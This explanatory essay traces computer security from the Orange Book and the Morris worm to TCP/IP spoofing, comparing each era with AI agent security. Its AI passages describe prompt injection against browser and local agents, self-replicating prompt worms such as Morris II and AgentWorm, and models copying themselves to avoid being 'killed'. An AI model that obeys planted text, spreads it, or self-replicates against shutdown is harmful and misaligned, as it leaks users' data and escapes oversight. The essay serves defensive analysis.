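Christodorescu and colleagues use an example to show why least privilege is difficult for agents. GitLab is a website where programmers store code and discuss numbered issues. A user tells a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". A reference monitor that checked the agent's requests against the user's row would let the agent do anything the user can do in GitLab, including deleting the project. The agent needs its own row that fits this task, and that row has to change if the user then asks it to "summarize issue 745 for me".

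| Task | Page for issue 745 | Comment box on issue 745 | Everything else in GitLab and the browser session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment that the work is finished | Open | Write | No access |
| Summarize the issue | Read | No access | No access |

A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list its permissions in advance. For an agent, some component has to derive each row from the user's English sentence. By the second request, the agent has already read the issue page, which may contain text written by strangers. If the component that derives the policy also reads that page, a stranger can try to influence the policy. Erasing what the agent has read and starting again is secure, but the agent then loses everything useful it has learned. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest policy languages precise enough for a program to calculate how each added rule changes the agent's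 total privilege.

Even the right row leaves Lee's problem unsolved, because it lets the agent write anything in the comment box. If the user mentioned a password earlier in the conversation, planted text on the issue page might get the agent to include it in the comment. The monitor would allow the comment because the agent has permission to write there.

To enforce the row, designers must decide where to put the monitor, because the same kind of click might post a comment or delete a project. One research system, ceLLMate, checks the browser's messages to the website rather than the clicks, since posting a comment produces a recognizable message whatever clicks led to it. The website's developers have to describe what the messages mean. Another system, CaMeL, has the model write its plan as a program before acting, so that ordinary software can analyze it. This works well when each tool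 has a clear meaning, as "send email" does, but poorly for an agent whose only tools are a mouse and a keyboard.

Now suppose issue 745 depends on issue 746. A good summary would cover both, but the row denies access to everything except 745. To read 746, the agent would have to widen its own permissions because of something it read on a web page, which is also what an attacker would want it to do. Browsers face a similar problem when a page loads scripts from elsewhere, and they manage it because each script comes from a known address and runs under restrictions. A model has no such reliable record of where its text came from, and separating instructions from data inside the model remains unsolved.

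Letting a second model write the rows or judge each request would undo an improvement the group made between its two papers. In 2025, Christodorescu and colleagues described the agent's model as part of the trusted computing base, so its unpredictability weakened every guarantee. The 2026 paper moves the model outside and treats it as an operating system treats an untrusted program, so that its mistakes and even hostile behavior should not matter as long as the monitor works. A second model that writes the policy would be part of the trusted base again. Making it give the same answer to the same input would not make it trustworthy, because an attacker can vary the input. Nor could anyone prove that it enforces the intended policy, since no precise statement exists of what it should allow in every situation. By Anderson's standard, it would be worse than GCOS III, because an engineer could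 at least read GCOS III's instructions one at a time.

The 2026 paper therefore proposes translating the user's words into a formal policy that a small, predictable monitor enforces. Checking that the translation is accurate remains an open problem, because English is ambiguous and any automatic check of its meaning can make mistakes. A formal policy still has a practical advantage over a well-trained model, because removing a permission from the policy can never allow something it previously forbade. Retraining a model to refuse one request may change its response to another.

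### How much operating systems already answer

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They argue that operating systems research has already addressed the problems others present as unique to agents, so new frameworks are mostly unnecessary. In their comparison, the model is an untrusted user, the software that runs it is the kernel, and the model's tools are system calls.

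They tested sixteen attacks on four open-source agents that run on a user's own computer and accept add-ons from strangers. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All sixteen succeeded against OpenClaw, the best known of the four, and eleven succeeded against NemoClaw, which encloses OpenClaw in a restricted environment. Nanobot, a deliberately small agent, was vulnerable to seven of the fifteen attacks that applied to it. IronClaw, whose developers made security a priority, was vulnerable to seven of twelve. Four attacks did not apply to IronClaw partly because it has fewer features, a benefit consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of economy of mechanism.

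Two attacks succeeded against every agent. In one, a user tells the agent a secret and another user simply asks for it. Time-sharing systems faced this problem in the 1960s and solved it by giving each user's work a separate space. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate attempt at such separation in any of the four agents. This is strong evidence for their argument because the developers left out a decades-old defence against an inherited threat.

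The results also suggest that the model matters more than the comparison with an untrusted user implies. The main tests used an open-weight Qwen model. When Pirch and colleagues ran OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 instead, only five of the sixteen attacks worked. Five is a minimum, because they had not adapted the attacks to the new model, as a patient attacker would. The same change barely helped IronClaw, where the number of successful attacks fell from seven to six.

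For most of the sixteen tests, a developer could write down the correct answer in advance. For example, users should not read each other's secrets, and an agent should not rewrite its own code. This is not true of the other attack that succeeded against all four agents, in which the agent sends a message to someone at an outsider's request. The test counts this as a failure, but sending messages is part of an assistant's job, and a monitor can distinguish proper messages from improper ones only if it has information about what the owner wanted at that moment. Pirch and colleagues concede that separating data from instructions is harder for language models than for processors, and that some agent capabilities remain insecure by design. Their recommended permissions for add-ons, such as denying a weather tool access to private email, would prevent a good deal of harm, but a monitor could not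 use them to determine whether the agent summarizing issue 745 may open issue 746.

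## The Orange Book and why its ratings did not carry over to networks

Anderson's panel had set out what a secure system needed, but a buyer in the 1970s could not easily tell which products met those requirements. Some manufacturers invited teams to attack their systems and advertised the result when a team found no flaws. In 1981 the US Defense Department set up a Computer Security Center at the National Security Agency to evaluate commercial products for free and publish the results. The Center issued its grading scheme, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, in August 1983, and the Department of Defense (1985) made a revised version its official standard. Most people called it the Orange Book, after its cover.

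### Seven grades

The scheme has seven classes. The lowest, D, is for products that the Center evaluated but that failed to qualify for a higher class. Each higher class includes all the requirements of the class below it.

| Class | Main additions |
|---|---|
| C1 | Users log in, and can decide who shares their files |
| C2 | An audit log ties actions to individual users, and the system clears leftover data before reusing storage |
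| B1 | The system labels data by sensitivity and enforces rules based on the labels |
| B2 | The rules cover everything in the system, a formal model states the policy, and the developer searches for covert channels |
| B3 | The trusted computing base meets the requirements for a reference monitor, including being small enough to analyze |
| A1 | No new features, but the developer uses formal methods to verify the design |

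A covert channel is a way to signal through something not meant to carry messages. For instance, one program might repeatedly fill and empty a disc while another watches how much space is free.

The biggest change comes at B1. In the C classes, protection depends on what a file's owner allows. From B1 upwards, the system also enforces two rules that the owner cannot waive. A program may read data only at or below its own level, and may write only at or above it. The second rule partly solves the supply clerk's problem from the previous section, where a borrowed program copied a file to a place the program's author could reach. A program running at the Secret level cannot write the file's contents into a Confidential file, but it can still copy them into another Secret file. Marvin Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* points out that even an A1 system does nothing to confine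 information within a single level.

Schaefer became the Center's chief scientist in 1982 and helped write the criteria. According to this retrospective, the drafters argued about whether to have a single ranking of classes. One proposal would have let developers choose the requirements that suited each application. Roger Schell, who had helped break into Multics and was now the Center's deputy director, objected that procurement officers knew how to specify purchases but not how to compare competing designs, so they needed a short, ordered list. Schell won, and a colleague modelled the labels on bond ratings.

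To grade a system in the C classes, the department's testing guidelines called for at least five new attempts to get around its protections, over one to three months. For A1, they called for at least twenty-five attempts over three to six months, by a team in which two people had already tested another system. Evaluators also examined the design, because the department expected systems in the higher classes to get their security more from how engineers had built them than from testing.

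### One machine, one policy, one authority

The Orange Book was written for a standalone computer enforcing an explicit security policy. The Department of Defense described the product evaluation as "completely divorced" from particular applications and environments, so a grade was not meant to show that an installation was secure. An official responsible for the installation then had to decide whether the product was good enough for its users, data and building. That official could, at least in principle, inspect everything else that mattered.

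On a network, security depended partly on other people's machines. The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Network Interpretation* (1987) offered two ways to think about this.

The first approach treats the network as a single trusted system. One authority approves the whole network under one policy and one security architecture. The trusted computing base is divided among the machines, and each part controls access to the data on its own machine. No program may directly access another machine's memory, so every access is local and a local monitor checks it. A network built this way can receive an Orange Book rating.

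The second applies when different organizations built and approved the machines separately. Each machine has an accreditation range, which is the span of sensitivity levels that its own authority trusts it to keep apart. A machine may send information only to a neighbour approved for the level of that information or a higher one. The network as a whole might get no grade, and the approving official then has to accept the risk without one.

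Giving one rating to a network of differently rated machines could also mislead. The National Computer Security Center gave the example of two A1 machines connected to two B2 machines. The network could be rated no higher than B2, but that rating is a poor guide to how far to trust the link between the two A1 machines.

### The cascade problem

Suppose an agency runs two computers. System A holds Secret and Top Secret data, and all its users have at least a Secret clearance. System B holds Confidential and Secret data, and all its users have at least a Confidential clearance. The agency approved both because each has to separate only two neighbouring levels. It now links them so they can exchange Secret data, which both are allowed to hold.

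1. An attacker defeats the protection on System A and relabels a Top Secret file as Secret.
2. System A sends the file to System B. This looks like any other transfer of Secret data, and the rule for neighbours permits it.
3. The attacker defeats the protection on System B and relabels the file as Confidential.

Someone with only a Confidential clearance can now read a Top Secret file. Under the department's guidelines, a B3 machine would have been acceptable for a range that wide, but nobody has approved either of these machines for it. Neither machine can detect the problem by checking its neighbour, because the problem depends on the whole path.

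Millen (1991), in *The Cascading Problem*, gave a more exact definition. Let R(a, b) be the risk of someone moving data from level a down to level b. A system's penetration resistance is the greatest risk for which an authority could soundly approve it. A cascade exists when the risk along a path is greater than the resistance of the systems an attacker must defeat. Millen cautiously took that combined resistance to be the resistance of the strongest system on the path. If each step down counts as one unit of risk, and A and B are each good enough for one step, then

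R(Top Secret, Confidential) = 2 > max(1, 1) = 1.

One could reasonably object that breaking two systems is harder than breaking one. Millen discussed an argument that two B2 systems with independent flaws could resist attack about as well as a B3 system, or even better. If an attacker has a one in ten chance against each system and the flaws are independent, the chance of defeating both is one in a hundred. But if both run the same operating system, a single flaw may open both, and the chance stays close to one in ten. Millen noted that independence is hard to demonstrate.

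An administrator can remove a cascade by replacing A or B with a stronger system, or by cutting the link. Encryption helps if B only relays messages between A and a third machine, because B then cannot read the contents, but it does not help if A and B need to exchange data with each other.

There is also a quick test for cascades. If every pair of accreditation ranges either has no level in common or has one range inside the other, a network with simple levels like these cannot have a cascade. A and B fail this test because their ranges overlap only at Secret. A network that fails may still have no cascade, since the test ignores which machines are connected. Millen found that a system that also divides data into categories can pass the test and still have a cascade, and recommended an algorithm that examines the paths themselves. Spinellis, at the University of the Aegean, later compared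 the main algorithms for finding cascades.

The cascade is an amplified threat by the definitions used here. Millen acknowledged that people could already carry a tape from one standalone machine to another, so the path could exist without a network. A network makes the transfer routine, and malicious software can use it without anyone visiting either machine.

### What joining can destroy

A cascade requires someone to break both machines, but connecting machines can also cause problems when each one works as specified. Suppose two machines label their data accurately but use different codes for the same level. Their network then fails the requirement for accurate labels, even though each machine meets it. Conversely, machines that each handle one level and cannot label data can form a network that handles several levels, if suitable interface units connect them. For these reasons, the National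 Computer Security Center concluded that making every component meet a requirement was "neither necessary nor sufficient" for the network to meet it.

Schaefer recalled that researchers at an Air Force summer study in the late 1970s had already debated whether anyone could verify the security of a system made from smaller ones, but did not settle the question.

Theorists later showed that connecting two systems can break even a mathematically precise security property. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference, which holds when the actions of users with access to secrets cannot change what other users see. Some systems behave partly at random, so researchers needed a looser version, in which whatever the other users see must be consistent with any secret activity. In the late 1980s, Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each have a property of this kind but lose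 it when connected.

In a simplified example, machine A receives secret messages from its users and also exchanges secret messages with another machine at random times. At noon it announces whether its total number of messages is odd or even. This reveals nothing about the users, because one more or one fewer random message would have changed the answer. Machine B works the same way but has no users. Suppose A and B are connected. Every message on the link counts toward both totals, so if A's users sent *u* messages and *L* messages crossed the link, A's total is *u* + *L* and B's is *L*. If A announces "odd" and B announces "even", anyone who hears both knows that *u* is odd.

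Neither machine malfunctioned. A was safe only as long as nothing else revealed information about the random traffic, and B revealed some. McCullough also proposed a stricter property that still holds when systems that have it are connected. Engineers can therefore build secure systems from separately verified parts, provided they choose a suitable property before verifying them.

### Why the ratings lost ground

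Networks were only part of the Orange Book's trouble. Schaefer's account puts much of the blame on the evaluations themselves.

The Orange Book's wording was less precise than its authors had thought, and they disagreed about what they had meant. Each dispute required a formal interpretation, which could take from weeks to years. Interpretations tended to add requirements, so a developer could fall behind the standard even though it had not officially changed. Some manufacturers abandoned products because the hardware became obsolete during evaluation.

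By the time a product passed evaluation, the version on sale was several maintenance releases ahead of the one evaluated. The Center created a programme for carrying ratings over to new releases, but during Schaefer's time there it could not agree on how this should work for classes B2 and above, where the structure of the system mattered most.

Demand for rated products was weak. Many users found the label rules confusing, and Schaefer could not persuade most of the Center's own managers to use products from its list. Some military buyers insisted on an A1 rating when B1 would have been enough. When the Air Force asked for B2, a procurement officer rejected the requirement as anticompetitive because only Multics had that rating.

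People outside the Center also worried about the supply of secure products. In 1988 the Defense Department's research agency asked for a study that would consider commercialization as well as research, and the National Research Council published it as *Computers at Risk* in 1991. The committee included Willis Ware and several others who had worked on the systems and standards of the previous two decades. It concentrated on sensitive but unclassified information. The Orange Book's higher classes were a poor fit for much of that information, since a company may have trade secrets and payroll records but no system of clearances.

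The National Computer Security Center's *Use of the TCSEC for Complex, Evolving, Multipolicy Systems* (1994) shows how far practice had moved from the original assumptions. Its title names three features the 1983 scheme had not been designed to handle. An international standard, the Common Criteria, eventually replaced the Orange Book. It lets people define different requirements for different kinds of product, much like the proposal Schell had defeated.

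Schaefer still thought a single rating scale was right, because buyers cannot easily compare products that meet slightly different requirements. Manufacturers would not build trusted systems without a published standard to aim at, and evaluators found technical problems in Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, which the developers then corrected. This is good evidence that evaluation improved some products, but weaker evidence that the scheme improved computing generally, since Schaefer also complained that a generation later almost nothing on sale offered as much protection as Multics. That shortage is consistent with a scheme that worked but lost its customers, or with one whose costs exceeded what its benefits were worth to them.

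Schaefer was also among those who had opposed publishing the network volume, arguing that engineers knew much less about building secure networks than secure operating systems. But organizations were connecting their machines anyway, and the people who had to approve the connections needed some guidance.

### A tested model and a deployed agent

Testing an AI model by grading its replies to prompts is like an Orange Book evaluation, because both examine a product outside the setting where people will use it. An agent adds tools, permissions and often a memory, and these can change after the test.

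A cascade can form between two agents. Suppose one agent reads a manager's private email and writes summaries in the team's notes. Its owner accepts this because only the team can read the notes. A second agent reads the notes and posts updates on a public website. Its owner accepts this because the notes normally hold nothing very sensitive. Together, the two agents create a path from the private mailbox to the public. A single agent with a memory can create the same path by reading the email in one session and posting to the website in a later one, even if each session's permissions look reasonable.

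The argument that two barriers are better than one is weak if both agents use the same model. A planted instruction that fools the first agent may well fool the second, provided it survives the summary. This kind of shared flaw is easier to recognize than it was with operating systems, because the owner can check which model each agent uses.

The comparison fails in two important ways. First, in the 1987 example an attacker has to defeat each machine's protection, but an agent may include a private detail in its summary because it seems relevant. Second, a B2 grade gave an official some basis for deciding how wide a range of data a machine could handle. Nobody has an equally settled way to rate how reliably a model keeps private and public information apart, so the risk calculation lacks an input.

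The software around the model matters too. In the tests by Pirch and colleagues, described in the previous section, replacing Qwen with GPT-5.5 stopped most of the attacks on OpenClaw but barely helped IronClaw. The tests were small, but a single security score for each model could not have predicted both results. Testing the model without any agent software would not provide a simple baseline either, because some of the attacks involve rewriting program files or sending a message to an outsider, and a model on its own has no such files and no way to send messages.

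A test result for an agent therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, software, tools, permissions and memory. An owner can record most of that combination and repeat the tests when part of it changes. Memory is harder to test this way, because it changes every time the agent learns something, and freezing it would defeat its purpose. The single-system view of 1987 suggests putting a fixed monitor at each tool, which would partly solve the problem by enforcing the same limits whatever the memory contains. In the example above, a monitor could stop the second agent from posting anything drawn from the notes until a person has read it.

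## The Morris worm of 1988 and threats that spread by themselves

In the cascade problem, an attacker defeats one machine and then has to defeat the next. A program that copies itself can keep spreading without its author, from every machine it has already reached. The best-known case began on the evening of 2 November 1988, when a program by Robert T. Morris, a Cornell graduate student, started spreading across the Internet. Self-copying code had existed for several years by then.

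### Viruses before the worm

Fred Cohen, a graduate student, wrote an experimental virus in November 1983. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. When someone runs an infected program, the virus uses that person's permissions to infect any other programs they can change.

*Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes the first trials. Cohen spent eight hours preparing the virus, hid it in a new program that drew diagrams of file structures, and announced the program on a shared computer's bulletin board. In each of five trials, the virus obtained every permission on the system within an hour, and once in under five minutes. The administrators then banned further security experiments.

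In 1984 Cohen tested a virus on a computer that enforced label rules like those the Orange Book required from class B1 upwards. The virus spread from a lower security level to a higher one without exploiting any bug, because the rules let a user with a high clearance run a program from a lower level.

Cohen traced the problem to three properties of useful computers. They let people share information, let recipients pass it on, and can treat any information as a program. Isolation was the only policy he could prove safe, but it was unacceptable to anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work.

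### What the worm did

Cohen's virus waited for people to run infected programs. Morris's program did not need them to do anything. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, called it a worm, meaning a program that runs independently and sends complete working copies of itself to other machines. In outline, each copy did the following:

1. It collected the names of other computers from files and network tables on the machine it had reached.
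2. It tried several ways of getting a short starter program to run on each of those computers.
3. The starter program fetched the main program, in versions for two types of computer, and ran whichever version worked.
4. The new copy disguised itself, guessed local users' passwords to get into their accounts elsewhere, and began again.

The worm got into some computers through a testing feature of sendmail, a program that delivers mail. The feature let a remote sender supply commands in place of a recipient's address. The worm also exploited a buffer overflow in the program that answered "finger" requests, which are queries about a computer's users. In addition, it guessed passwords and used a feature that let trusted machines connect without one.

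Many of the weaknesses the worm used were already known. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, noted that several people had told the software's developers at Berkeley that sendmail's testing feature was on by default, yet the next release still had it on. The finger program used an old library routine that did not check the length of its input. Experienced programmers knew that such routines were dangerous, although few people seem to have suspected finger. Morris's father had co-written the 1979 study that showed how easily a computer could guess passwords. Some sites told Spafford that the worm's simple method quickly broke more than half of their passwords.

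The worm harmed machines by overloading them, though it did not destroy files. Copies piled up because the worm's check for copies already running was faulty, and one copy in seven skipped the check. At the University of Utah, the number of programs waiting for the processor reached 100, when fewer than 10 was normal for that kind of machine. The overload also made the worm noticeable. Eichin and Rochlis considered the overload critical to the worm's failure, so a better-written worm might have lasted longer.

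### How many machines

Press reports put the number of infected computers at about 6,000. Eichin and Rochlis trace this figure to a television crew's visit to MIT. Staff there mentioned that the Internet had 60,000 hosts and estimated that the worm had infected 10 percent of MIT's own 2,000, a rate that was "a pure guess". Reporters applied that rate to the whole Internet.

*Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found no official count of infected machines, partly because no organization was responsible for making one. It cited a Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network and estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infections. Spafford's figure of less than 5 percent of machines also implies fewer than 3,000.

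Reports from individual sites are a poor basis for estimating the total number of infections. At one SRI research centre, between a third and a half of more than 120 machines had the worm, while the University of Pennsylvania logged 210 attempts on machines that were all immune. According to a message from Stanford, the worm had reached most of the campus's Unix machines, of which there were apparently about 2,500. If so, Stanford alone would account for a large part of the lower estimate. The evidence supports a total in the thousands, but not a much more precise figure.

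### Old flaws on a new network

The labels below compare the same shared computer in two settings, one with terminals but no link to other computers and the other on the Internet in 1988.

| What the worm did | Without the network | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed passwords using a file anyone could read | Any user of the machine could do this | Amplified |
| Exploited a buffer overflow | A local user could exploit the same kind of error | Amplified |
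| Used a testing feature as a trap door | Only that machine's users could reach a trap door | Amplified |
| Used one machine's trust in another | There was no other machine to trust | New |
| Copied itself | Cohen's virus spread among one machine's programs and users | Amplified |
| Travelled to other computers unaided | Somebody had to carry a tape | New |
| Overloaded its host | One user's program could already slow the machine for everyone | Amplified |

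The worm was remarkable because it spread without human help, but defenders stopped it mainly by repairing old flaws. Eichin and Rochlis argued that the network had worked perfectly and the faults lay in a few application programs, and that defences therefore belonged on the hosts. A new threat may thus depend on older threats that have been amplified, and designers can sometimes defeat it without inventing a new defence.

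### The arithmetic of spread

Let R be the average number of hosts that each infected host infects before someone cleans it. If R is 2, one infected host leads to 2 more, then 4, then 8. The tenth round adds 1,024 hosts and brings the total to 2,047. If R is 0.8, each round is smaller than the last, and an outbreak that starts from one host reaches 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 hosts on average, including the first.

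R depends on how many hosts each copy tries, what share of them run software it can attack, and how often an attack on that software succeeds. Suppose a copy tries 40 hosts, 10 percent run the vulnerable software, and half of the attacks on those succeed. Then

R = 40 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 2.

If only 4 percent ran that software, R would be 0.8 and the outbreak would die out. GAO reported an estimate that three-quarters of the Internet's computers ran some version of Unix. A worm that could attack all of those Unix computers would have an R of 15 in this example, and its third round would add 3,375 hosts.

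Identical software helps a worm spread, a problem often called monoculture. Morris's worm could infect only two types of computer running Berkeley-derived Unix, so most hosts were never in danger. Eichin and Rochlis concluded that "diversity is good", but Spafford thought that promoting incompatible software would be the wrong response because it would leave fewer people with the knowledge to fight the next attack.

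Both arguments have some support from 1988. Diversity protected most of the network, but it also slowed repairs. One manufacturer told GAO that it had to distribute about twelve patches for one flaw, because it sold several types of computer with several versions of Unix.

A worm spreads more slowly as it runs out of vulnerable machines, so defenders can stop it without repairing every one. If each infected machine would infect an average of R others when none are protected, defenders must protect more than 1 − 1/R of the vulnerable machines. That threshold is half when R is 2 and fourteen out of fifteen when R is 15.

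An average also hides large differences between hosts or users. On one system that Cohen measured, a virus in an ordinary user's account would have spread to 24 other users on average over about ten hours, while one in a system account would have reached 160 in about a minute. Protecting a few well-connected accounts could therefore slow a virus far more than protecting the same number chosen at random.

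### CERT and shared reporting

On 3 November 1988, people who understood the worm had trouble telling anyone else. A researcher at Berkeley worked out the finger attack at about eight in the morning and emailed colleagues, who did not read the message for more than twelve hours. Programmers at Purdue, MIT and Rochester worked it out again that evening. Many sites had shut down their mail to keep the worm out, but it could still get in by other routes, and the shutdown mostly blocked the instructions for stopping it. An anonymous warning sent at 3:34 that morning, with three steps for stopping the worm, took more than a day to get through.

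DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, responded by setting up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). Its coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University had five staff and could call on more than 100 specialists. Its jobs were to coordinate emergency responses, handle information about vulnerabilities and repairs, and promote preventive measures. Early accounts differ on CERT's date and scope. GAO dates it to mid-November and describes a mandate covering all the Internet's research users. Spafford writes that a break-in on 29 November prompted its creation, and that its charter did not extend to every network on the Internet.

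Shared reporting gave sites a place to report anything odd and find out whether others had seen it too. Earlier warnings let people remove a worm before it has tried as many hosts, and faster repairs reduce the share of hosts it can attack. However, CERT could only recommend those repairs. More than a month after the worm, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied patches for the sendmail and finger flaws. Berkeley had issued a patch for a different flaw, in a file-transfer program, in October 1988, but intruders were still finding unpatched machines in November and December. Publishing a repair also revealed the flaw to attackers.

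GAO wanted a body with a wider role in setting policy for the whole Internet. Its report and Spafford's both date from CERT's early days, so they are evidence of the center's purpose but not of whether it made later outbreaks smaller.

### Prompts that copy themselves

In 2024 Stav Cohen and colleagues used prompt injection in a research demonstration of a self-replicating prompt called Morris II. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes how it spread through email assistants that look up stored messages before they write. A planted message led an assistant to copy the message's text into what it wrote, and the next assistant to retrieve that text did the same. Lee and Tiwari showed that instructions could also spread through messages between cooperating agents.

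Whether such a prompt is a virus or a worm depends on the definition. By Spafford's definitions it is a virus, because text cannot run without an agent to read it. GAO distinguished the two by whether they need human involvement to spread, which would make the prompt a worm, because nobody has to open anything. GAO's *Information Security* described the ILOVEYOU outbreak of 2000 as both a virus and a worm. ILOVEYOU mailed itself to everyone in a victim's address book, but only after the victim opened an attachment, and it harmed only users of Microsoft Windows.

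Researchers have since tested self-copying prompts on more capable agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports an attack on OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Pirch and colleagues also tested. The attack succeeded 63 percent of the time across five models and kept spreading over several steps. If that rate applied to every contact, an infected agent would need to reach only two others for R to exceed 1, since 2 × 0.63 = 1.26. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its internal testing system, GPT-Red, had found self-replicating injections. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied the text into their own emails and files, but their tools were simulated and OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulation.

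Other experiments have tested programs or models that spread. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that uses a language model, small enough to run on a single graphics processor, to look for a weakness in each machine it reaches. In an isolated virtual network, it spread among machines that differed from one another. Individual attacks often failed, but other copies could keep trying. Page's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (2026) notes that experts disagree about how alarming this is. At Fudan University, 11 of 32 models copied themselves when researchers gave them prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026).

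These are all laboratory results. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* covers a warning from Anthropic's researchers in October 2026, but that warning is a forecast. Second Thoughts' 2025 essay *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* reported no known malicious prompt injections in practice, except for some clumsy hidden text in research papers asking AI reviewers for praise. It argued that this was not reassuring, because viruses became a serious problem only 10 to 15 years after personal computers went on sale. Agents have also become more common since the essay was published, so the lack of known attacks in 2025 is weak evidence about 2026.

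### Is there a monoculture of agents?

Many agents run on the same few models, so text that misleads one may mislead many others. Pirch and colleagues found that the choice of model matters with OpenClaw. But AgentWorm spread with five different models, although its overall rate of 63 percent could hide one that resisted well. All its targets ran OpenClaw. Agents may therefore form a monoculture through their software as well as their models, and mixing models would not necessarily protect them. Diversity is also a weaker defence against the adaptive worm, which does not need every machine to have the same flaw.

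A company that hosts a model can change it for all its customers at once, whereas in 1988 every site had to install Berkeley's patches for itself. This advantage doesn't help people who run downloaded models on their own computers, and it requires a change that works. According to Cross, OpenAI plans to train future models against self-reproduction, but training makes a response less likely without ruling it out.

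A prompt spreads less reliably than Morris's worm, which sent exact copies of its files. An agent may ignore the planted text or lose part of it in a summary. Suppose an infected agent sends 30 messages before its owner notices, a fifth of them reach other agents, and 40 percent of those agents obey the text and pass it on. Then R, the average number of agents that each infected agent infects, is 30 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 2.4. If the agent needs approval for most messages and sends only 10, R falls to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out, even though the model is as easy to fool as before.

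Limiting what agents can send is thus a promising defence, even while prompt injection remains unsolved. *AgentWorm* calls on developers to make restrictive settings the default. Cohen's measurements suggest limiting the best-connected agents first, such as one that writes notes that all the company's agents read.

Cohen also described a rule that counts how many times information has passed from one user to another and blocks further sharing beyond a set number. The same rule for agents would stop a spreading prompt after a few steps. But the counts would build up as secrecy labels do, so ordinary messages would soon reach the limit too, unless the agent regularly cleared its memory.

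Warning people about a self-replicating prompt could be harder than warning them about the worm was in 1988. The MIT team published a detailed account of how the worm worked, which could not itself infect a computer, but withheld the reconstructed source code because someone could easily have altered it and released a more harmful version. A bulletin that quotes a self-replicating prompt might infect an agent that reads it, so people who issue warnings may have to describe the prompt without reproducing it.

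## Trusting remote machines and remote tools, from TCP/IP to the Model Context Protocol

Morris's worm got into some computers without a password because they accepted connections from machines that their users or administrators had chosen to trust. Software that receives a message over a network has to identify the sender from little more than the message itself.

### Trust based on addresses

Computers on the Internet exchange data using a family of protocols, or shared rules, called TCP/IP. The data travels in packets that carry the sender's address and the recipient's. The sending machine fills in both, so its owner can easily falsify the sender's address. Even so, the remote-login programs in Berkeley's version of Unix let people log in without a password if their packets gave a trusted machine's address as the sender's.

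Steven Bellovin's *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite* (1989) described several ways to exploit this. A false address alone is not enough, because the server's reply goes to the address's real owner. Robert T. Morris found a way around that in 1985, three years before the worm. Suppose a server accepts commands from a trusted machine, T.

1. The attacker makes an ordinary connection to the server and notes its starting number. TCP numbers the data in each connection, and a caller has to confirm the server's starting number before sending anything.
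2. The attacker requests another connection, this time giving T's address. The server sends the new starting number to T, where the attacker cannot see it.
3. The attacker calculates the number anyway, because Berkeley's software raised it by a fixed amount every second and by half that amount for each connection.
4. The attacker confirms the number in T's name and sends a command, which the server carries out.

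T would normally reject the unexpected reply, so the attacker might wait until T was down for maintenance. The official TCP specification required a much faster counter, running at about 250,000 steps a second, but Bellovin calculated that this would not be enough to prevent the attack. An attacker who could predict the timing to within 10 milliseconds would have 2,500 numbers to choose from. At five seconds per attempt, the attack had a reasonable chance of working within about two hours and was nearly certain to work within a day.

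In *A Look Back at “Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite”* (2004), Bellovin reprinted the paper with comments on what had held up. The main warning had held up, and by then the Internet's standards body accepted address-based authentication only in very restricted circumstances. The paper had also described routing attacks, which mislead the machines that decide where packets go. For years these were the only attacks in the paper that nobody had seen in practice, but by 2004 spammers were briefly hijacking routes to send mail that was hard to trace.

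Routing mistakes could do as much damage as attacks. One Internet provider wrongly announced that it had the best routes to most of the Internet, and routing took more than four hours to stabilize even after the provider switched off the router responsible. Checking neighbouring routers' identities does not solve this problem, because an honest neighbour may pass on a false route from another router.

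Bellovin had been wrong about what the Berkeley programs trusted. They looked up the name for the caller's address and checked that name against a list. Whoever owns a block of addresses controls the result of that lookup, so an attacker who owned one could call from a genuine address and give it a trusted machine's name. The 1989 paper had also praised Hesiod, a name server that used cryptography to protect its answers in transit. Bellovin now considered that praise a mistake, because a genuine Hesiod server might itself have received false data.

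### An attacker on every line

An alternative to trusting addresses already existed. Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, assumed that an intruder could put a computer on every communication path, and so could copy, alter, replay or forge any message. They acknowledged that this view might seem extreme but called it "the only safe one" for designing authentication protocols. They also assumed that each party had a secure computer to work on. If both assumptions hold, a recipient can confirm who sent a message only by checking that the sender knows a secret key, whatever route the message took.

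*On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) models the intruder mathematically. This saboteur can obtain any message, start a conversation with anyone and receive messages from anyone. The saboteur cannot break the encryption but can still defeat a carelessly designed protocol. In one such protocol, Alice sends Bob her name and E<sub>B</sub>(M), a message M encrypted so that only Bob can decrypt it. Bob's computer acknowledges by returning E<sub>A</sub>(M), which only Alice can decrypt.

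1. Zoe intercepts E<sub>B</sub>(M) and sends it to Bob under her own name.
2. Bob's computer follows the protocol and acknowledges with E<sub>Z</sub>(M).
3. Zoe decrypts the acknowledgement and reads M.

Alice can prevent this by encrypting her name along with M, so that Bob's computer can check who wrote the message. Surprisingly, encrypting M an extra time before adding the name makes the protocol breakable again.

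The assumption that an attacker controls the whole network lasted partly because it saves designers from guessing which cables or companies an attacker might control. A protocol that is safe on the worst possible network stays safe when the network changes. Dolev and Yao also gave efficient procedures that a computer could use to decide whether certain simple protocols were secure under their model. Meadows (1995) considered the original model too restricted for most protocols. Later researchers generally kept the intruder and described the other participants in more detail.

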